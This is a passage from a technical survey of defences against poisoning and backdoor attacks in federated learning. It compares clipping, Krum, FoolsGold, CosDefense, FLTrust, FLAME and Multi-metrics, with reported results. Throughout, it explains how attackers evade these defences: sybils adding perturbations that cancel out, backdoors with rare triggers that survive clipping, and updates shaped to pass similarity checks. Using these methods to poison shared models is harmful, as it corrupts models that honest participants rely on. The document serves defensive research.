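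These experiments used IID data, where honest updates resemble one another more than they usually do in federated learning. With non-IID data, honest updates spread out more, so the same z permits a larger shift. A server could also flag updates that are too close to the mean or identical to others, whereas Krum favours both.

### Backdoors that need little length

Some backdoors require only a small change to the model, especially those with an unusual trigger and a common ending. Bagdasaryan and Veit measured the update that makes a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". After 80-fold scaling, its length was 53.3. The length fell to 26.7 when they replaced "is" with the much rarer word "tastes", and rose to 89.5 when they kept "is" but made the model suggest the rarer word "palatable".

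Backdoors with rare trigger words also last longer. Clients of this word predictor change only the parameters for words they use, so few honest updates overwrite these backdoors.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to other tasks. Its attacks target inputs that a model would normally handle correctly but that rarely occur in anyone's data, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the backdoored model labels as trucks. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues report that these backdoors survive clipping, added noise, Krum and Multi-Krum when 0.5% to 1% of all clients are hostile. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked 7s, and their training worked against the backdoor.

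Wang and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, if slightly altered inputs (adversarial examples) can fool an untampered model, a small change to the model's parameters can plant a backdoor. A length limit is therefore less likely to catch backdoor updates to models that are easy to fool in this way.

Later attacks choose the trigger to withstand clipping. *FTA* reports that its backdoor needs a much smaller norm than earlier ones and that clipping affects it less. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker one client out of 100. The server picked ten clients per round and the attack lasted 50 rounds, so the hostile client took part about five times. Before training on its trigger, the client optimised the trigger against several simulated versions of the shared model. On CIFAR10, tightening the clipping bound from 1.0 to 0.1 lowered the attack's success rate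 from 100% to 90.6%, while the rate for an earlier attack, A3FL, fell from 99.2% to 23.7%.

If the ten clients have equal weight, a bound of 0.1 lets the attacker move the model by at most 0.01 with each update, or about 0.05 over the whole attack. It is surprising that such a small change could have much effect, and part of the effect may not come from the updates. A trigger optimised against copies of the model may already work as an adversarial example, and restricting updates cannot remove whatever part of the effect comes from this.

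### Is a length limit enough in practice?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that limiting the length of updates is enough to defend against untargeted poisoning in systems with thousands to billions of clients. Their strongest attacker knows the server's length limit, trains the model to make more errors, and scales the resulting update to that limit. This attack exploits the fact that a limit on length doesn't restrict direction. With up to 1% of clients hostile, it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three of their datasets. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean did no better, although Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation when a round includes thousands of clients.

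Limiting the change in each round does not limit the total over many rounds, because small pushes in the same direction add up. In the EMNIST example, 0.1 per round could in principle become 10 after 100 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore ran the attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients hostile. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean were unaffected, while the model with a length limit lost just under five points. That loss is modest for such a long attack, but larger than the one they describe elsewhere as negligible. Centred clipping, which limits an update's distance from a reference vector instead of its length, is one attempt to deal with this drift.

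Their conclusion does not extend to backdoors. They note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, even though it has no effect as an untargeted attack. This removes most of the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues. An untargeted attacker has to overcome the updates of all the honest clients, because they all train on ordinary inputs, but those updates do little to counteract a rare backdoor.

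The share of hostile clients also matters. Sun and colleagues had an attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all clients being hostile, and found that backdoors became much less effective when the share fell below 1%. The successful attacks on clipped systems by Wang and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues used shares of 0.5% to 1%. That is plausible for a consortium of 100 organisations, but for an app with a billion users it would mean millions of compromised phones. Neither result shows what a rare backdoor could achieve against clipping if 0.01% of clients were hostile, the largest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for model poisoning.

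Clipping is useful even when it fails to stop an attack, because it does not depend on recognising the attacker. It prevents one-round model replacement unless the backdoored model is already very close to the current one, and it forces the attacker to control more clients or take part more often. Designers therefore often combine clipping with other checks. FLAME, for example, also filters updates by direction.

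Clipping has another advantage over Krum in systems that use secure aggregation. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, but a length limit applies to each update separately, so a client could in principle prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that such cryptographic proofs existed, but that making them efficient enough for federated learning was still a research problem.

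## Defences that use direction, and what they miss

Clipping does not change a short update, even one that points backwards. Cosine similarity can expose such an update, because reversing an update changes the sign of its cosine with the reference vector. Comparing directions can also reveal several clients that push the model the same way with updates of ordinary length. *FedSECA* (2024) uses two published attacks, including the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues, to show that hostile and honest gradients can have similar L2 norms even though their directions do not align well. Cosine similarity did not work consistently across attacks either.

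*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* shows that two attackers can be enough to poison a model without scaling up their updates. Ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, while each attacker held 1s labelled as 7s and trained in the normal way. The final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one attacker and 96.2% with two, because the two together outweighed the only honest client that had any 1s. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

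### FoolsGold step by step

FoolsGold looks for such groups by checking which clients resemble one another too closely. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between the totals of every pair of clients i and j. It can give more weight to parameters with large values in the model's output layer, which have more influence on the answer.
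3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, vᵢ.
4. If vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, it multiplies sᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. This step, called pardoning, protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
5. It gives each client a score of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, then divides all the scores by the largest one.
6. It converts each score g into ln(g/(1 − g)) + 0.5, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This is the client's weight in the aggregation.

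Suppose two sybils have totals with a cosine of 0.98, and an honest client's total has a cosine of 0.30 with one and 0.20 with the other. Pardoning lowers the honest client's 0.30 to 0.09. The honest client scores 0.91 and each sybil scores 0.02. The division changes these scores to 1 and 0.022, and step 6 turns them into weights of 1 and 0.

Step 6 turns any score below 0.38 into 0 and any score above 0.62 into 1. Without this step, 990 sybils with a weight of 0.022 each would together count as much as 22 honest clients. Step 5 divides by the largest score, so the clients that resemble others least always get full weight, whether or not they are honest.

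### How well FoolsGold works

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, tested FoolsGold on digits, faces, network-intrusion records and product reviews, with 10 to 50 honest clients. When five sybils joined ten honest clients on digits or faces, the attack success rate stayed at about 1% or less, however much the clients' data overlapped. Most of these experiments left out the history and the parameter weighting. Separate tests show what happens when the server omits one of the other parts, or the history, in conditions where it matters:

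| Test | Part omitted | Measure | Full version | Without the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 sybils, very noisy updates | History | Attack success | 0.26% | 35.3% |
| Network intrusion, 5 attacks at once | Pardoning | Error on attacked classes | 19.7% | 99.9% |
| Digits, 990 sybils and 10 honest clients | Step 6 | Attack success | 0.18% | 92.9% |

In the network-intrusion test, attack success was negligible with or without pardoning. But without pardoning, the model almost entirely stopped recognising the attacked classes, because the server also rejected the honest clients with data from those classes. A low attack success rate can therefore coincide with serious harm to honest clients.

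FoolsGold does not stop a lone attacker, and Fung and colleagues leave scaled-up updates to other defences. They tested FoolsGold combined with Multi-Krum against five sybils and a simultaneous, separate model-replacement attacker. FoolsGold alone kept the sybils' attack success rate to 0.1%, but the lone attacker succeeded, reducing the model's accuracy to 69.9%. Multi-Krum alone stopped the lone attacker, but the sybils' success rate reached 98.2%. With both defences, the attack success rate was 0.2% and accuracy was 91.6%.

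### Honest clients that look alike, and sybils that do not

FoolsGold also penalises honest clients with similar data. In the first version of *Mitigating Sybils*, accuracy fell as the honest clients' classes overlapped more, and it fell most on the network-intrusion data. Those records have 41 features, compared with 784 for the digits and 10,000 for the reviews, and random variation separates clients less when there are few features. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* notes that in some experiments FoolsGold failed to train the model at all.

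The history can add to this problem. Suppose two honest updates in the same round have a cosine of c because they share a common part, and everything else in them varies randomly from round to round. If the common part keeps its direction, the cosine between the clients' totals after T rounds is

Tc / (Tc + 1 − c)

With c = 0.01, this gives a similarity of 0.50 after 100 rounds and 0.91 after 1,000. Honest clients that look unrelated in any single round would then look like colluders. In real training, the common direction changes and non-IID data give each client lasting differences from the others, so the similarity should rise less. FoolsGold depends on those differences, so the more uniform the clients' data, the weaker the evidence that a similar pair is colluding.

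Sybils can avoid sending similar updates. *Mitigating Sybils* tested pairs of sybils that add opposite perturbations to the same harmful update. If the harmful update has length 1 and the perturbation has length 3 and is perpendicular to it, the cosine between the two submitted updates is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. When the server adds the submitted updates, the perturbations cancel and the harmful update remains.

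This attack succeeded on digits when FoolsGold compared all the parameters, but its success fell close to zero when FoolsGold compared only the most important 10% or fewer. Digit images have large black areas that affect neither the model's accuracy nor the attack, so the smaller comparison excluded perturbations hidden in the parameters for those areas. When the server compared only 1%, honest clients began to look like colluders and accuracy fell. Separating important parameters from unimportant ones is harder in a deep network, where FoolsGold judges importance only in the output layer.

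Sybils can also hold back their harmful updates whenever their accumulated updates become too similar. This defeated FoolsGold in principle, but with the strictest similarity limit reported, the attacker needed at least ten sybils for every honest client that opposed the attack. An attack on plain averaging needs only slightly more sybils than opposing clients.

### CosDefense

CosDefense, a method by Yaldiz and colleagues, computes the cosine similarity between each client's last-layer update and the shared model's last-layer weights. The server takes the absolute value of each cosine, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and removes every client whose score is at or above the mean.

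The rescaling does not affect which clients are kept, because it moves the mean along with the scores. Because the threshold is the mean, CosDefense removes at least one client in every round unless all the scores are equal, even when every client is honest. If a client with rare data regularly scores high, the model may learn little from that client's data.

Yaldiz and colleagues tested the defence on non-IID data. The server picked ten of the 100 clients each round. At round 200, 30% of the clients turned malicious and began sending reversed versions of the mean honest update, the attack from *Fall of Empires*. The table gives the final accuracy after 1,000 rounds. Guessing would achieve 10%.

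| Dataset | No defence | Krum | Clipping, then median | CosDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 9.8% | 9.8% | 19.3% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 10% | 10% | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 10% | 10% | 20.9% | 52.0% |

The advantage is large, though the setting is unfavourable to Krum. With ten clients in a round, Krum's proof holds only if at most three are hostile. Here the average is three, and random selection picks more than that in about a third of rounds. In another test, on digits, Krum and the clipped median remained effective while fewer than 30% of clients were hostile, but CosDefense had the best accuracy at every hostile share from 10% to 40%.

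The reason CosDefense works is less clear. The server cannot detect the attackers from reversal alone, because it drops the sign of the cosine and so gives an update and its reverse the same score. The attackers may score high because they send something close to a mean, in which the clients' individual parts have largely cancelled. Suppose an honest update has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3 that is perpendicular to both the shared part and the weights. The shared part alone then has a cosine with the weights about three times that of the whole update. If this is the reason, an attacker whose updates included an ordinary amount of individual variation would be harder to detect. The experiments cover only this one untargeted attack, so they do not show whether backdoor updates would also score high.

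### Why defences disagree about high similarity

FoolsGold and CosDefense treat high similarity as a warning sign, while other defences look for low similarity. FLTrust, for example, gives no weight to an update that points away from the server's own. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) tracks the angle between a client's successive updates, on the view that a client that is really training keeps advancing towards a goal. These approaches are compatible because each compares different vectors and is designed for a different attacker.

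| Comparison | Warning sign | Assumption | When it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update with a mean or trusted update | Low similarity | Honest clients share the reference's direction | Honest data are unusual, or attackers move the mean |
| Client's update with its own earlier ones | Low similarity | Honest clients advance steadily and attackers do not | The attacker pursues one fixed goal, such as a backdoor |
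| Clients' totals with one another (FoolsGold) | High similarity | Sybils are more alike than honest clients | Honest data are similar, sybils vary their updates, or there is only one attacker |
| Last-layer update with the model's weights (CosDefense) | High similarity | Honest updates are closer to perpendicular to the weights | Attackers send updates that are also nearly perpendicular |

A server could combine several of these tests, for instance by requiring updates to agree broadly with a trusted direction without being near-copies of one another. But two defences conflict when they compare the same clients with each other and give opposite results, as Krum and FoolsGold do.

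Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested both on the same attacks. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a small model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Sybils joined at round 10 of 50. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance. FoolsGold scored 0.889 without an attack. The table shows the results when ten sybils joined the ten hospitals. The cosines follow from the amount of noise each sybil added to a common random vector.

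| What the sybils sent | Cosine between sybils | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical random vectors | 1 | Below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| The same with slight individual noise | 0.99 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| The same with moderate noise | 0.92 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| The same with heavy noise | 0.50 | 0.897 | Failed |
| Updates trained on reversed labels | Not given, but high | 0.113 | 0.892 |

Krum failed when the sybils' updates formed the tightest cluster. FoolsGold is designed to detect that pattern, but it failed when the sybils' updates were less similar to each other than the hospitals' updates were. Even with only five sybils, a third of the participants, its AUC fell to 0.464, and by round 26 it gave the sybils all the weight.

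FoolsGold can exclude honest clients and keep sybils when the honest clients' totals are more alike than the sybils' are. If the honest totals have a cosine of 0.9 with one another and the sybils' totals have 0.5, the honest clients score 0.1 and the sybils 0.5. Dividing by the largest score gives 0.2 and 1, and the final weights are 0 for the honest clients and 1 for the sybils.

The model had only 4,225 parameters, and the hospitals' updates shared a strong common signal. In a large model, where honest updates can be nearly perpendicular, sybils with a cosine of 0.5 might still have stood out. Heavy noise therefore may not defeat FoolsGold in every setting, but the result does show that the server needs to know how similar honest updates are to each other before it can interpret similarity.

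Tertulino and colleagues propose verifying each hospital's identity before letting it take part, which works against sybils whatever updates they send. It doesn't protect against a verified hospital that turns hostile. When the two largest hospitals reversed their labels, identity checks with plain averaging gave an AUC of 0.411. Taking the median of each parameter instead of the mean raised the AUC to 0.893, since two hostile hospitals out of ten are a small minority.

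Malicious updates can also have high cosine similarity. *Enhanced model poisoning attack and multi-strategy defense in federated learning* presents ScaleSign, an attack whose updates provably have higher cosine similarity than honest ones. It succeeded up to 98.23% of the time against SignGuard, a defence that examines the signs of an update's entries. A malicious update can look more typical than an honest one if it deviates less from the direction that honest updates share. For example, an honest update with a shared part of length 1 and a perpendicular individual part of length 3 has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared direction. An attacker that sends the same shared part plus a perpendicular harmful part of length 0.5 has a cosine of 0.89, so any minimum similarity that excludes the attacker also excludes the honest clients.

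### Harm inside an honest-looking update

Cosine similarity depends on an update's direction and not its length, so an update with a harmful part can still score high if a larger part looks honest. For example, an update with a part of length 3 along the reference and a harmful part of length 1 at right angles to it has a cosine of 0.95. Multiplying the whole update by 100 increases the length of the harmful part to 100 and leaves the cosine at 0.95. A server that checks only direction therefore limits the harmful share of an update but not the amount of harm.

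A high cosine similarity can also hide parameters that move in the wrong direction. If an update has 100 equal entries and an attacker reverses the sign of five, the altered update still has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original. Those five entries may have a disproportionately large effect on the model's answers.

*Sine* (short for "Similarity is Not Enough"; Kasyap and Tripathy, 2024) presents an attack that exploits such weaknesses in cosine similarity and applies to many aggregation rules, rather than being designed for one. Kasyap and Tripathy report that it increases the impact of poisoning by 20–30% and persists, preventing the model from converging.

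Kasyap and Tripathy's proposed defence, FL Trusted Coordinates (FLTC), replaces the single cosine with a check on each coordinate. The server compares the direction and size of each coordinate's change with those in a trusted update, and aggregates only the coordinates that pass. Kasyap and Tripathy report that this limits the impact of poisoning to 2–4%, even for attacks adapted to the defence. In the example with five reversed entries, a check of this kind could catch each reversal separately. However, the trusted update must now be a good guide to every coordinate as well as to the overall direction. Updates from honest clients with unusual data may differ from it in many coordinates, and the server could then discard information that only those clients can provide.

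## How defences combine length and direction

Combining a length limit with a direction test covers both reversed updates, which the limit misses, and updates enlarged a hundredfold, which the direction test misses. Controlling length can also make the direction test more reliable. In the three-client example, B's enormous update shifted the mean so far that B appeared aligned with it, while the honest clients, A and C, appeared opposed. If the server first rescales all three updates to the same length and weights the clients equally, the cosine similarity to the mean is 0.97 for A, 0.99 for C and −0.94 for B.

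Some backdoor updates have neither an unusual length nor an unusual direction. An attacker can restrain the training, or scale the update down, until it resembles honest ones, as Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) point out in *FLAME*. Their defence adds random noise to deal with such updates, while Huang and colleagues add another measure.

### FLTrust: weighting by direction, rescaling by length

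FLTrust gets its reference vector from the server, which trains the current model on about 100 trusted examples in every round. Call the resulting update r. For each client's update uᵢ, the server computes a trust score tᵢ and a rescaled update vᵢ, then combines them into a change g to the shared model:

- tᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, r))
- vᵢ = (‖r‖ / ‖uᵢ‖) uᵢ
- g = (t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + tₘvₘ) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₘ)

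The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which the reference has length 1 and an honest update adds a perpendicular part of length 3.

| Update | Norm | Cosine | Trust score | Parallel part after rescaling | Perpendicular part after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Scaled tenfold | 31.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Reversed | 3.16 | −0.32 | 0 | – | – |
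| Reversed and shrunk to a tenth | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | – | – |

The enlarged update ends up identical to the honest one, so the attacker gains nothing by scaling it. The reversed updates get no weight at either length.

A real server's update would also have an individual part, because 100 examples are a small sample. If that part also has length 3 and is perpendicular to the clients' individual parts, honest cosines fall from 0.32 to 0.10. Lower scores narrow the gap between honest and reversed updates, but are otherwise harmless because the server divides by their sum.

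*FLTrust* tested six datasets, with 20% of clients hostile. The table shows the model's error rate on CIFAR10 photographs, where random guessing would give 90%. The "trim attack" targets rules such as the trimmed mean and the median. The adaptive attacker knows all the honest updates and r, and optimises the malicious updates against FLTrust's formula.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Median | FLTrust |
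|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 54% | 25% | 18% |
| Trim attack | 81% | 51% | 75% | 20% |
| Adaptive attack | 90% | 58% | 82% | 20% |
| Scaled-up backdoor | 90% | 44% | 25% | 18% |
| *Attack success of that backdoor* | *100%* | *7%* | *96%* | *2%* |

Under FLTrust, the backdoor's success rate was 3% or less on all six datasets. Hostile clients cannot change the reference update r within a round, so FLTrust can work even when most clients are hostile. Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust's error on CIFAR10 stayed close to the normal level with up to 60% of clients hostile.

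The set-up was favourable in that every client took a single training step per round. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* found that honest updates are noticeably more alike after one step than after several.

*FLTrust* also reports what happens to the error rate when the server changes one part of the method. These results are for non-IID digits.

| Version | No attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack | Scaled-up backdoor |
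|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Negative cosines kept as weights | 28% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| No rescaling | 5% | 8% | 6% | 94% |
| Only long updates rescaled | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Server's own update included in the average | 7% | 10% | 94% | 8% |

A server that trained on only its own 100 examples had an error of 21%, so the clients' updates are worth using even when some are malicious.

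Rescaling mattered most against the scaled-up backdoor, as expected from the geometry. FLTrust also lengthens short updates, on the theory that they are more likely to come from honest clients, but this reduced the error by at most one percentage point. The two 94% entries for the scaled-up backdoor have the same attack success rate, 8%, so one may be a copying error.

Setting negative cosines to zero mattered even without an attack. The paper attributes this to updates with negative scores harming the average, but a negative weight reverses a backward-pointing update, so it pushes the model forward. The problem is probably the division by the sum of the scores. When positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the sum approaches zero and the step becomes enormous. If the sum turns negative, the step reverses.

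FLTrust depends heavily on its trusted data. CIFAR10 has ten equally common classes. The adaptive attack raised the error to 27% when 40% of the trusted examples came from one class, and to 68% when 60% did. At 80%, the model was no better than guessing even without an attack. Huang and colleagues also object that a small trusted dataset probably contains none of the rare inputs that some backdoors target, so the server's update gives no information about them.

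There is also a proof that the trained model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many clients are hostile. The proof assumes that the trusted data and the clients' data come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which is not true of neural networks. The bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to trusted examples, so with 100 examples and hundreds of thousands of parameters, it is too loose to guarantee much.

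### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME needs no trusted data, but it does need more than half of the clients in each round to be honest. The server takes four steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of clients.
2. It groups similar clients with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves isolated points out. A group must contain more than half of the clients, so at most one can form, and the server discards everyone outside it.
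3. It finds S, the median L2 norm of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and clips the remaining updates to S.
4. It averages them with equal weights and adds random noise to every parameter.

Because honest clients are a majority, S always lies within the range of honest lengths. The group size in step 2 protects against decoys, which are random updates sent by some of the attackers. Decoys can defeat a defence that always splits clients into two groups, because they may form one group while the backdoored updates join the honest ones in the other.

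The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = (S/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where ε and δ are the usual parameters of differential privacy, and smaller values mean more noise. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model which barely depends on any particular training data cannot retain a backdoor. Their formal argument covers linear models and uses S as an estimate of how strongly the model depends on its data. For neural networks, the support is experimental.

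In one such experiment, 40 of 100 clients tried to hide malicious network traffic from an intrusion detector. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then ordinary accuracy.

| Noise (σ) | Noise only | Clustering and noise | Clustering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 80.5% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5%, 66.7% | 0%, 66.7% | 0%, 100% |
| 0.10 | 0%, 54.2% | 0%, 66.1% | 0%, 87.6% |

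Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that ruined the model. With clustering, a tenth of that noise was enough, and clipping restored the lost accuracy.

The parts can also make up for one another's failures. In another test on network traffic, 80 of 200 clients mixed in different amounts of poisoned data, so that their updates filled the gap between honest and malicious ones. With clustering alone, the attack success rate was 100%. The full defence reduced it to 0%, although its clustering still missed most of the attackers. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which more easily counteracts updates that stay close to honest ones because they have less effect.

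On three datasets, FLAME also reduced the success rate of a backdoor trained to evade anomaly detection from 82–100% to 0%. Accuracy was at most 0.4 percentage points lower than without an attack. Clipping and noise without clustering also stopped this backdoor on CIFAR10, but lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points.

When Huang and colleagues compared FLAME with their own defence, it performed worse than in its original paper. An attack that splits the trigger among several clients had a success rate of 37% against FLAME on CIFAR10, compared with 3% in the original paper. They attribute this result to the high share of attackers, 40% of the participants in each round.

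It is also unclear how far FLAME's clustering measures direction. Nguyen and colleagues choose cosine because scaling an update does not change it, but their formula compares the clients' whole models. If w is the shared model and u and v are small updates perpendicular to it, then

1 − cos(w + u, w + v) ≈ ‖u − v‖² / (2‖w‖²)

FLAME clusters clients by the cosine distance between their full models, each of which is the shared model plus that client's update. This amounts to clustering on the L2 distance between updates, which depends on their lengths. It can still expose attackers, but FLAME may behave differently if a programmer subtracts the shared model first, because the cosine distance then compares only the directions of the updates.

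### Adding Manhattan distance

The defence by Huang and colleagues, called Multi-metrics, computes three numbers for each client: the Manhattan and L2 distances between the client's model and the shared one, and the cosine between the two models. For each measure, the server adds up the absolute differences between this client's number and everyone else's. The three totals form a vector x, and the client's outlier score is

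√(xᵀ C⁻¹ x)

where C is the covariance matrix of the totals across clients. Using C puts the measures on a common scale and avoids counting a deviation twice when two measures rise and fall together. The server discards a fixed share of clients with the highest scores, whether or not there is an attack, and averages the rest.

Manhattan distance can add information because it depends on how widely an update spreads its changes. An update with an L2 norm of 3 has a Manhattan length of 30 if it changes 100 parameters equally, but only 6 if it changes four equally. An attacker who matches the L2 norm of honest updates may therefore still stand out by Manhattan distance.

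Huang and colleagues tested each combination of measures on CIFAR10. The PGD attack keeps the malicious model within a set L2 distance of the shared model, and its edge-case version targets rare inputs. The table gives attack success rates.

| Measures used | Model replacement | PGD | Edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No defence* | *64.8%* | *14.4%* | *55.1%* |
| L2 distance | 0.6% | 17.8% | 54.1% |
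| Cosine | 2.2% | 30.0% | 66.8% |
| Cosine and L2 | 0.6% | 16.1% | 63.8% |
| Manhattan and L2 | 1.1% | 28.6% | 67.4% |
| Manhattan and cosine | 1.7% | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| All three | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.1% |

Against both forms of PGD, combining cosine and L2 distance did slightly worse than no defence. A filter that removes honest clients and misses hostile ones increases the attackers' share of the average. But this is weak evidence against combining length with direction, because the cosine between whole models mostly measures the update's length, as L2 distance already does.

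Manhattan distance, L2 distance and cosine similarity work well together on these attacks, but the results don't clearly show why, or what Manhattan distance contributes. If it worked by revealing concentrated changes, pairing it with L2 distance should have helped, but that pair failed against edge-case PGD, while Manhattan distance and cosine similarity nearly succeeded.

The method of combining the measures mattered just as much. When Huang and colleagues divided each of the same three measures by its maximum instead of using the covariance matrix, attack success rates were 25.6% for PGD and 62.2% for edge-case PGD.

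On other data, Multi-metrics cut a backdoor's success rate from 89% to 6% for tweet sentiment and from 61% to 0% for loan records, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each. On CINIC10, a larger set of photographs, it cut the success rate from 36% to 5%, but accuracy fell by almost four points.

### Separate checks, weights or a joint score

| | FLTrust | FLAME | Multi-metrics |
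|---|---|---|---|
| Use of direction | Sets each client's weight | Decides which clients stay | Part of a joint score |
| Use of length | Rescales every update to the server's | Clips long updates to the median | Part of a joint score |
| Main assumption | The trusted data are representative | Most clients in the round are honest | Most clients in the round are honest |

Separate checks on length and cosine accept every combination of permitted values, including combinations that honest clients never produce. Suppose every honest update has a parallel part of length 1 and a perpendicular part between 2 and 4. Honest lengths then run from 2.24 to 4.12 and honest cosines from 0.24 to 0.45, but longer updates have lower cosines. An update with a length of 4 and a cosine of 0.4 passes both checks, although an honest update of that length would have a cosine of 0.25.

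A joint score can detect this mismatch if it accounts for whether each value is high or low. The score in Multi-metrics would probably miss it, because it adds up absolute differences, which treats an unusually high cosine like an unusually low one. A joint score is also harder to interpret because a high score could have several causes, whereas when FLAME discards a client, the operator knows that the clustering was responsible.

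Weighting avoids a sharp cut-off. Under FLTrust, an honest client whose update barely agrees with the server's keeps a little influence, while FLAME would either discard the update or count it in full. But weighting also gives more influence to any update that agrees closely with the server's, including an attacker's. An attacker with a cosine of 0.89 gets 2.8 times the weight of an honest client with 0.32, whereas FLAME would count them equally if it admitted both.

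### Checking updates that the server cannot read

All these defences inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Each client could prove on its own that its update is within a length limit, but a cosine check also needs a reference vector that everyone agrees on. If that reference is the mean of the clients' updates, nobody can calculate it until all the updates are in, and publishing it reveals something about them.

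A reference from trusted data avoids this difficulty. Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, carry out FLTrust's checks with two servers that must not collude. Each client adds a random mask s to its update u and sends u + s to one server. The other server knows s but never sees u + s. Both know the reference r, and

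u·r = (u + s)·r − s·r

so each server can compute one term with ordinary arithmetic. One subtraction then gives the dot product that the cosine needs. The length is more difficult:

‖u‖² = ‖u + s‖² + ‖s‖² − 2(u + s)·s

The last product multiplies a vector that only one server has by a vector that only the other has. The servers compute it with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. This takes at least one modular exponentiation per parameter, at about 2.9 milliseconds each, compared with 0.00005 milliseconds for an ordinary multiplication.

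Checking an update's length therefore takes more computation than checking its direction, even though it needs no reference. Some earlier systems reduced this computation but left themselves open to attack. SAMFL lets clients report their own norms, which a malicious client can falsify. DefendFL uses only cosine similarity, so it has no defence against scaled-up updates.

Qin and colleagues cut the cost by compressing each masked update before computing its length. They multiply it by a random matrix that turns millions of entries into k numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ, this changes the squared length by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided

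k ≥ (4 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε²

About 330 numbers are enough to keep the error within 20% with 99% probability, whatever the size of the model. The servers have to keep the matrix secret from clients, because an attacker who knew it could send a very long update in directions that the compression erases.

With up to 40% of clients malicious, the system matched the accuracy of unencrypted FLTrust. Compression made it 25 to 35 times faster and reduced traffic between the servers about 17-fold. Even without compression, it needed less than 1/500 of the computation of ShieldFL, an earlier encrypted defence based on cosine similarity. However, the tests appear to use a 512-bit encryption key, and this kind of encryption generally needs at least 2,048 bits to be secure, so a real deployment would be slower. One of the servers can also see the length and cosine of every client's update.

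Lesaignoux and colleagues address distrust of the server. Their server reads the updates but has to prove to outsiders that it filtered and averaged them correctly. Each client rescales its update to length 1 and publishes cryptographic commitments, which fix the values without revealing them, to the rescaled update and to its original length. The reference m is the mean of the rescaled updates, and the server keeps a client if its cosine with m is at least T. For a rescaled update u, this is equivalent to

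u·m ≥ 0 and (u·m)² ≥ T² ‖m‖²

This form avoids divisions and square roots, which take a lot of computation to prove. The condition u·m ≥ 0 is necessary because squaring removes the sign. The threshold T is public, but the proofs do not reveal which clients the server excluded, so attackers get less feedback for crafting updates that only just pass.

Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate these times for one round:

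| Parameters | Clients | Time to produce the proofs | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

If the server might collude with clients, each client must also prove that it rescaled its update correctly. With a million parameters and 1,000 clients, these proofs add 2.6 minutes of work for each client and 28 minutes of checking. Hospitals that train a model together over weeks may find these delays acceptable.

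Across six attacks and three datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points with the filter, compared with 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum. The design looks weakest against attacks that greatly enlarge an update, and none of the attacks tested relied on this. After filtering, the server multiplies each accepted update by its original length, and nothing in the protocol keeps that length within the range of honest updates. A malicious update with an acceptable direction could therefore dominate the average, and the server would still correctly prove that it had followed the rules. Limiting the committed length would add little overhead, since it is one number per client. The limit would work even if a client misreported its length, because the server multiplies by the committed number.

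## How variation among honest clients limits both signals

Honest updates differ from one another in length and direction, so any limit on either has to allow for that variation. As the variation grows, a strict limit rejects more honest clients, and a limit loose enough to accept them gives an attacker more freedom.

### The threshold trade-off

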